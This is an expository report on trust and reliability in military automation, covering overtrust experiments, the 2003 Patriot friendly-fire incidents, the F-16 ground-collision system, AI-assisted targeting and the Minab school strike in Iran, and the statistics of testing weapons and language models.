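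Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater reliance. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them beforehand that mistakes could kill children. The robot warned that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed at random. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

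The first experiment had 135 participants from a university sample in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their decisions about whether to kill reversed what their first answer had implied in 61.9% and 66.7% of such cases, respectively. Accuracy also fell when the robot disagreed, from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, where it was worse than chance.

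The robot's form made little difference. A physically present humanoid had no more influence than one on a screen. In the online experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9% of the time for a humanoid that chatted and gestured, and 65.1% for a camera-equipped machine that gave its opinions in a text box. Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, those who reversed their answer had initially been 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept it.

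Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly tend to overtrust unreliable AI, and their participants did trust the robot more than its real reliability warranted. But when a person and a robot disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, so a person who is right 72% of the time should switch if she thinks the robot is right more often than that. Participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so switching was reasonable given what they believed. Their error was in forming that belief without seeing a single confirmed success, whereas the operator in the worked example had 20 results to go on.

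The studies inferred trust from behaviour and from ratings of the robot's intelligence, and didn't ask participants directly how much they trusted it. The researchers did not recruit military personnel, and they stress that their task doesn't resemble real targeting procedures. The results show how people behave when they are unsure and get no feedback, conditions that may be common in war, but they don't show how often a trained drone crew would defer to a machine.

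### Experiments with military cadets

There is much less evidence from military personnel. In earlier work, Paul Lushenko found that respondents in some American military samples trusted AI in principle but held conservative views about its proper use and oversight. Such surveys measure attitudes rather than behaviour. Findings also may not transfer from one group or technology to another. Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, studied young adults, military participants and older adults, and warned that earlier results might not apply to consumer technology.

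Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the survey group did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. The estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group after counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

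Cadets also responded to information about the adviser's reliability, switching nearly twice as often when the experimenters described it as extensively tested. Describing the adviser as an AI rather than a person made little difference. The comparable members of the public showed no significant response to either description.

The two groups' trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. A person's views of AI did not significantly predict whether they followed bad advice, so the questionnaire would have told a commander very little about which soldiers were most likely to follow a faulty machine. The groups differed more on whether AI is more accurate than humans. On balance, the public agreed that it is, while the cadets slightly disagreed.

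Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%. The adjustment for practice scores helps account for this difference in skill, but it can't remove every difference between people who choose a military academy and people who don't.

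The study also reports that both groups showed "algorithm aversion", rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably far too high. The advice was right in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice they got. The count seems to include trials in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so it is weak evidence that cadets distrust reliable machines.

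In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five options for saving soldiers or civilians, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

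The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser changed their answer, just under half of each group. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. Just over half of the 30 returned to their original choice. Because every cadet received advice, the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again.

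Tossell and colleagues measured how much the robot's advice influenced the cadets. Trust came up only in the cadets' written explanations, where they gave trust in their teammate as one reason for their choices. The worked example cannot be used to judge whether they relied on the robot too much, because it requires a success rate and the dilemma had no correct answer. Whether a cadet should have followed the robot depended on whether it weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives as the cadet did, and three months of good target checks could not have shown whether it did.

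## What has the use of automated systems by armed forces shown about trust?

Unlike the experiments, armed forces use automated systems where lives depend on them. These systems have killed friendly aircrews and saved pilots who would otherwise have crashed. The most evidence exists for two older systems, a missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and a device that pulls fighter jets out of dives. Evidence about the AI that helped American officers choose targets in Iran in 2026 is more limited and more disputed.

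### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van where a small crew watches symbols on screens. The computer compares each object's speed, height and path with stored criteria and labels it as an aircraft or a particular kind of missile. The battery also sends a coded radio signal that equipment on friendly aircraft should answer. The crew can approve each launch or put the battery in an automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it.

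In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The computer of a Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers operating the battery thought they were under attack. The jet did not answer their coded request for identification, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the jet's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

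The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, blamed several factors. The stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The soldiers were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

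About a day later, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned that a radar was tracking him, and he fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. The system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it covered, and the panel judged these engagements successful or probably successful. It also found that the batteries' procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, when a crew has no time to think about each object, but in 2003 Iraq fired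 few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

If a battery's computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, and each of the 41,000 sorties passed one battery, there would be about four false alarms. Alongside nine real missiles, nearly a third of the missile warnings would be wrong, even though the computers had classified 99.99% of friendly aircraft correctly. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know what share of warnings are right, and that share falls when there are more friendly aircraft and fewer enemy missiles. The panel similarly noted that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

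John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the incidents, reported that classification errors had appeared in tests years earlier. The Army had not fixed them or taught crews to expect them. Hawley blamed uncritical trust in automation, and the Army seems to have trusted the system this way before its soldiers did. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado acted reasonably given how good they thought the machine was, as did the participants who deferred to Holbrook and colleagues' robot. Little in the soldiers' training would have corrected their belief.

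The panel recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system, better identification equipment, and better sharing of radar pictures between units. The Army revised the software and the training. Hawley was still unsatisfied in 2017. He thought crews spent too much time on routine drills to become good at judging when the machine was wrong.

Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that effective control over a machine requires an operator who can predict its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail, and correct it when it does. The crews lacked this control. The soldiers in Kuwait could have held their fire, but they had no reason to because they didn't know that the computer could misclassify a landing aircraft as a missile.

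Scharre also argues that a person who approves each attack is a natural fail-safe, because that person can halt a failing weapon before it does more damage. An autonomous weapon might, in the worst case, keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. The 2003 incidents fit this argument only in part. No Patriot destroyed a whole formation of friendly aircraft, but having a crew didn't save the first aircraft.

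### A system that pulls F-16s out of dives

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into ground they haven't noticed, or pass out from the force of a hard turn. In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which constantly predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid a crash, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system at any time.

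The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to stay out of the pilot's way, and to prevent collisions. It therefore acts later than almost any pilot would, which keeps unnecessary recoveries rare.

The Air Force began studying pilots' trust before the system reached the squadrons. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a study from 2012 to 2014 led by Nhut Tan Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge. Ho's team sampled test pilots, operational pilots, engineers and managers, and studied how culture and organisation affected their trust in the system and reliance on it. Air Force researchers then planned a four-year field study, with a large survey and visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. They wanted to follow trust as it developed and find out what was keeping it from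 matching the system's reliability.

Ho, the Air Force psychologist Joseph Lyons and their colleagues later reported that test pilots' trust depended on the near absence of nuisance recoveries, meaning ones the pilot didn't need. Pilots also trusted the system more because its recoveries resembled what a pilot would have done and because they could check its reliability in training. The main worry was that the system would take over at the wrong moment, for instance while a pilot was deliberately flying low.

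Operational pilots interviewed during the first year of the field study mostly trusted the system about as much as the researchers thought it deserved. Stories of jets it had saved raised their trust, but they remained somewhat sceptical. When something went wrong, they tended to blame a piece of hardware rather than the whole system. This fits Lee and See's view that trust is sturdier when people know something about how a machine works.

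The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that a cue on the pilot's display could change how pilots fly. The cue shows that a recovery is approaching. If pilots start to treat it as a guide to how low they can safely go, they will use up some of the margin the system was meant to add. In a separate comparison, less experienced pilots trusted the system no more than experienced ones did, but their answers suggested they were more likely to become complacent.

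In early 2015, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System was credited with its first save in service, an F-16 over Syria. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his jet dived at about the speed of sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the jet up. By the time its developers won the Collier Trophy, an American aviation prize, for 2018, it had been credited with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots. Later counts are above ten aircraft.

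Pilots' trust matters when they choose whether to leave the system switched on, because an unconscious pilot can't decide to rely on it. They had unusually good evidence for that choice. A jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash, so each save shows quite clearly what the system contributed. Needless activations are also less dangerous than Patriot's, since a needless recovery usually only spoils a manoeuvre, whereas a needless missile launch can kill two people.

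The pilot's goal and the system's objective are almost identical, since hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground. But the 737 Max crashes showed that a shared goal is not enough. The F-16 system does better partly because its task is very narrow and it gives way to the pilot. It also relies on a stored map of terrain, which rarely changes. Stored information about how a building is used can go out of date more easily, for example when a barracks becomes a school.

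### AI and the choice of targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Its planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Analysts at the time often spent sixteen-hour days watching such video, according to *Written Statement for the Record* by Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief.

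Maven now combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

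Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a more limited role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents, and attributes target suggestions to Maven. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because "generating" a target could mean finding a new one or moving an old one from a list into the day's plan.

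In both accounts, the software advised people, and people decided what to attack. Georgia Tech (2026) therefore classifies Claude as "a decision support system, not a weapon". Under the Pentagon's directive, a Tomahawk missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved is not an autonomous weapon, regardless of how the officer got them. So the Iranian case is evidence about trust in advice, but not direct evidence about trust in machines that choose and attack targets by themselves.

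Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He said the tools amplified human judgment, and that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works but how to scale it up. These figures measure speed and volume, but not whether the targets were chosen correctly.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data from a 2024 report, repeated by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures measure object recognition in images and predate the system used in Iran, so they can't show how good that system's advice was in 2026.

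#### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a non-profit that records civilian casualties, identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was walled off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016.

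American investigators preliminarily found in March that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command information that still coded the building as a military target, The New York Times (2026) reported. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by September.

People initially suspected AI of the mistake. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, rejected this, saying that the base would have been on a list human analysts had compiled over decades and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would also have rechecked the target in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since a simple internet search turned up the school. That depends on someone asking the AI to search, because a program that only summarises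 the files it receives will repeat any errors in them.

A different account came out in September, when Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates these findings, because AI was one cause among several.

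According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some of Central Command's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

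If that is right, the staff misjudged what Maven did more than how well it did it. They may have been right that Maven displayed the database faithfully, but they also trusted it to check the database, which its maker says was not its job. In Lee and See's terms, their trust lacked functional specificity. A figure for Maven's overall accuracy would not have helped them, because a score for spotting tanks doesn't measure how well a system detects stale records.

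The March and September accounts are therefore compatible. People built the faulty list, and other people may have checked it less carefully because they thought software was checking it. It is still unclear how much any lapse in checking contributed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, while retired general David Petraeus believed that a person had made the final decision. Both could be true, but neither would show that the building would have survived without Maven.

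American forces had made such mistakes before. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. These precedents weaken any claim that AI was necessary for the error at Minab, though AI may still have made it more likely or quicker.

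Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Using more AI could be a sensible response to overreliance on AI, because it gives a machine the job that staff had wrongly assumed a machine was already doing. But staff may now stop looking for stale records themselves, so someone needs to measure how many the new checks miss.

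#### Does a person's approval amount to a check?

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The five witnesses, including representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

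Defenders of the current system argue that people still make the final decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the ...". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the person approving a target has the time and information to refuse it.

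The time available to check each target depends partly on staffing. If one officer spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, which 63 officers could do in one eight-hour shift. A large headquarters could manage that, so the speed of the opening day doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets. With a tenth as many officers, each target would get three minutes. The Pentagon does not seem to have published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took.

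Lack of independent evidence is a harder problem for human review than lack of time, because a review without such evidence is weak however long it takes. If a reviewer consults the same outdated database as the software, the two will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. An officer would have learned nothing about the school in Minab from half an hour with that database, but might have from a minute with a recent satellite image. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review".

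### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments would probably have missed most of this. A participant who judges ten aircraft will almost never encounter an error that occurs once in 10,000 flights, but an air force flying tens of thousands of sorties will encounter several. Experimenters also usually put one person in front of one screen, which leaves out much of what went wrong in Kuwait and Minab, such as the radio equipment still in transit and the analyst's note in an unconnected system. A half-hour session also cannot show how pilots' trust in a machine develops over years of flying with it, or whether they begin to fly lower because of it.

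Accident reports also have a serious weakness, because investigators start from the failures. They don't study the Patriot crew that correctly trusted its system, or the officer who rejected a bad suggestion from Maven. Without those cases, it is impossible to say how often soldiers trust a machine too much. Investigators also have to infer trust afterwards, when they already know the machine was wrong. Holding fire on the Tornado looks obviously right now, but it would have looked reckless if the object had been a missile.

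Governments also control the evidence. CNN's Zachary Cohen reported that months after the Minab strike, commanders had still not ordered a standard review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. After American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, in which a man died, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military couldn't tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. If the records don't show which strikes used machine learning, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without it.

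Some researchers instead compare periods before and after a system is introduced. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced it, with no evidence that it had reduced harm. This is a reason to doubt promises that AI will make war less harmful to civilians, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. The F-16 field study had a similar limit, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign the system to some squadrons and compare their pilots' trust and habits with those of other pilots.

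Experimenters can make that kind of comparison, and they know the right answer to every question they set. They could put trained Patriot crews in a simulator, brief half of them on how a landing aircraft can resemble a missile, and give the other half the usual drills. If the briefed group held its fire on a simulated Tornado much more often than the other group, and still fired at simulated missiles in time, the Army would know the briefing worked.

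## Can a weapon's reliability be established before it acts without supervision?

Testing can only partly establish a weapon's reliability before it acts without supervision. With enough trials, testers can show that the weapon rarely makes a particular mistake in conditions like those of the tests. They can't show this for conditions they didn't test, which wars tend to produce, and this limitation matters most for a weapon that nobody can recall.

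### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon makes a mistake with probability p each time it has to decide whether to attack. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. After n trials without a failure, testers can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible. With the usual threshold of 5%, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

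p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The real rate may be much lower, but the trials can't show that. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

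One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. By the same standard, the mine-clearing robot that found 98 of 100 mines could have a true miss rate of about 6 in 100.

When testers expect some failures, they can calculate how many trials they need with a formula from *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), n ≥ (z/d)²p̂. Here n is the number of trials, p̂ is the failure rate in the tests, d is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a weapon fails about once in 2,000 trials, showing that its true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires a margin of about 1 in 2,000, and so roughly 7,700 trials.

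Armed forces have sometimes relied on far fewer tests. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot's tests against aircraft consisted of a few intercept flights, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths, according to *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for military testers. Even if 300 simulated flights had produced no false alarms, the error rate could still have been 1%, enough for about 410 false alarms in 41,000 sorties. If the rate had been one error in 10,000 flights, 300 trials would have had a 97% chance of producing no errors. Hawley reported that earlier tests had in fact revealed such errors.

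Live trials of new weapons are slow and expensive. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events, involving 114 soldiers in total, at which US Army researchers studied soldiers' trust in armed drones, four-legged robots and other systems. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones broke, and only four of six soldiers could finish a round of practice with the armed robot because it malfunctioned. The researchers wanted to measure trust rather than reliability, but their experience shows that a realistic trial can fall far short of 3,000 repetitions.

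Testers can save some effort. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing two robot control programs that stops as soon as the answer is clear and needs up to 32% fewer trials. The method can show which program is better, but not that either fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. Simulations and recorded images save much more effort, since a computer can classify 30,000 photographs in an afternoon, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to photographs like those.

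### Why half of a good classifier's attacks can be mistakes

As with the Patriot's warnings, a low error rate can still lead to a high proportion of mistaken attacks when few objects are hostile. A weapon might search an area containing 1,000 objects, 10 of them hostile, with a classifier that catches 99% of the hostile objects and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average it would attack 9.9 of the 10 hostile objects and 9.9 of the 990 others, so half of its about 20 attacks would be mistakes.

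In general, the share of attacks that hit hostile objects is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of objects that are hostile, s is the share of hostile objects the classifier catches, and f is the share of other objects it wrongly flags. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were hostile, the same classifier would attack 495 of them and 5 others, so only 1% of its attacks would be mistakes. To do as well where 10 in 1,000 are hostile, it would have to flag only about 1 harmless object in 10,000. Showing that would take about 30,000 clean trials on harmless objects.

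A single accuracy figure hides this problem. The classifier in the example is right about 99% of the 1,000 objects, but so is one that labels every object harmless, which would mean the weapon never attacks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives cautious bounds on the sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates, but a commander deciding whether to launch a weapon near civilians needs to know the false-alarm rate separately.

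Designers could require two classifiers to agree before the weapon attacks. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects and misses 1% of hostile ones, and their errors are independent, both will flag 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, and the weapon will still catch 98% of hostile ones. But two classifiers that use the same camera or learned from the same pictures will often make the same mistakes, so the second adds little protection against error.

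### What war does to the assumptions

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and that the weapon doesn't change after testing. Each of these assumptions can fail in war.

Many of the friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 had features that none of the real or simulated aircraft used to test the Patriot had. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023 and concluded that the reliability of autonomous weapons in operations "cannot be fully assured", because of unpredictable interactions between subsystems and unexpected situations. Ordinary artillery doesn't meet that standard either, but they also describe brittleness, a problem more specific to AI. Software that recognises objects well can struggle with a task only slightly different from the one it learned, so good results in one setting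 may not predict results in another that looks similar to a person.

An enemy makes a weapon's reliability harder to establish in advance by looking for its mistakes. Random tests estimate how often a machine fails in typical cases, but an enemy who learns that a mine-clearing robot misses plastic mines can lay only plastic ones.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports an experiment with a statistical procedure for certifying AI systems that allows for an adversary who adapts. The procedure was required to certify at least 80% of clean cases, but it never gave false assurance only because it certified nothing. Another procedure might do better, but a test strict enough to withstand such an adversary may also reject safe weapons.

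Software updates also pose a problem, because the 3,000 trials are evidence only about the version tested. An army that updated a weapon every month would have to run about 100 trials a day to repeat them for each version. It could run fewer if its engineers showed that an update left the targeting software's behaviour unchanged, but that is hard to show for a neural network, because retraining can unintentionally change its responses to other inputs.

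The trials may also be correlated. *Physical AI* notes that this can happen when robot trials share a setup or an operator, or when the robot runs continuously. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per session and ρ is the correlation between results within a session. If testers run 3,000 trials in 30 sessions of 100, and ρ is 0.1, they have the equivalent of about 275 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If no trial has failed, testers can't estimate ρ from the results and have to assume a value.

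Copies of a weapon that run the same software can all fail together. Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones every day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing that day. If the failures are independent, about one drone fails each day. If instead all the drones fail in lighting conditions that occur on one day in 1,000, the army might see no failures for years and then 1,000 in a day. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but a 100-day test programme would have about a 90% chance of missing the shared fault.

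### What the measured error rates of language models show

Researchers often measure the errors of frontier language models and publish the results. Some military software now includes such models, as Maven included Claude during the Iran campaign. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. It measures both a model's factual knowledge and its ability to identify gaps in that knowledge. In October 2026, their company, Artificial Analysis, removed questions that had become too easy.

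Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%.

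A rate of 59% applies only to the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If the model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to 177 of the remaining 300, or about 18% of the total. A low rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

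None of these figures can serve as a weapon's error rate. The questions test recall of academic and professional facts, while a weapon has to recognise objects through a camera or radar, often using different software. Nobody tries to deceive the model during the test, as an enemy might deceive a weapon. The share of attacks that are mistaken also depends on how many hostile and harmless objects the weapon meets, which the score doesn't measure. Nor do the figures directly measure how a model like Claude would perform in a decision aid, because summarising a document on the screen is a different task from recalling a fact.

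Artificial Analysis' early robotics test is a closer comparison. It measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 75, and the firm is adding harder tasks because the best models can already do most of the basic ones. Progress is quick, but success at basic tasks doesn't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on any task.

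Testers could also measure a weapon's guesses separately. A weapon should leave alone any object it can't identify, and testers could record how often it attacks such objects. They couldn't get that rate from an overall accuracy figure.

An update can also change a system a lot. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. The 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from the revised set of questions, so it doesn't show that the newer model is worse. There is clearer evidence of a decline in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the firm's general index but lost 14 points on a test of questions about software code, where it more often left out key facts. An army that looked only at the general score would have expected an improvement everywhere.

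### Reliable at what, where, and in whose hands?

Some critics argue that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use lawfully. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and soldiers who can still fight from those who are wounded or surrendering. If a weapon can't do this reliably, its users can't direct it at a military target as the law requires. Wood replies in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon's reliability depends on the task, the place, and the person using it.

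Wood starts with the example of a rifle, judging its reliability only by how often it jams. The rifle may work almost perfectly in a laboratory, jam more in a swamp and still more in a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make it unreliable within an hour. Its reliability also depends on the user, because a trained marine keeps sand out of the mechanism and may get better results in the desert than an untrained person gets in the laboratory.

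Wood argues that a system must be predictable to count as reliable, so its reliability depends partly on who is predicting. The engineers and crew who maintain an autonomous weapon also affect how well it works, so test-range results can't establish how reliable it will be for another team. Wood therefore wants to compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than machines with people.

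The base-rate calculation supports much of this. The same classifier makes mistakes in half of its attacks in one place and in 1% of them in another, so it makes little sense to ask how often its attacks go wrong without saying where. For the same reason, neither critics of these weapons nor defenders such as manufacturers can call a drone reliable or unreliable in general.

Wood's view also makes testing harder. Suppose an army wants separate evidence for five kinds of terrain, by day and by night, with few, some or many civilians nearby. That makes 30 combinations, which would require 90,000 trials at 3,000 clean trials each. The real number would probably be lower, because testers could infer something about a sandy desert from results in a rocky one, but they would have to justify each such inference.

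The rifle is a poor comparison for unsupervised weapons in two respects. The marine stays with the rifle and can clear it when sand gets in, while the crew of a drone without a radio link can correct problems only before launch. A drone whose classifier fails may also attack the wrong person, whereas a jammed rifle doesn't fire.

Wood's strongest example is an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench, operating in a small area for a short time. Wood suggests that this may need no more human judgement during the attack than shelling the trench would. That is plausible if the trench contains only enemy soldiers who are still fighting. But some may try to surrender after the launch, and the weapon would have to recognise this. An artillery crew might not see them surrender either, so the weapon could still be no worse than shelling.

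Wood's argument therefore defeats the claim that autonomous weapons are unreliable everywhere, but critics can still worry about where people choose to use them. A critic can accept everything Wood says about context and still point out that nobody has shown a given weapon can tell fighters from civilians in a crowded town. When a radar-seeking missile hits a civilian transmitter, Wood similarly blames the people who fired it where they shouldn't have. People choosing where to use a weapon need accurate information about the place, which American planners lacked at Minab, and that information has to stay accurate until the weapon stops operating.

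### How testers can build a case for a weapon

Safety and cybersecurity engineers have a method for handling this kind of limited evidence, and Tate (2021) recommends it for autonomous military systems in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*. Tate works at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and its intended users will dependably use it correctly.

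The last condition rules out machines that work only for ideal users. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom. He also cites AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs in ordinary clinics without improving detection.

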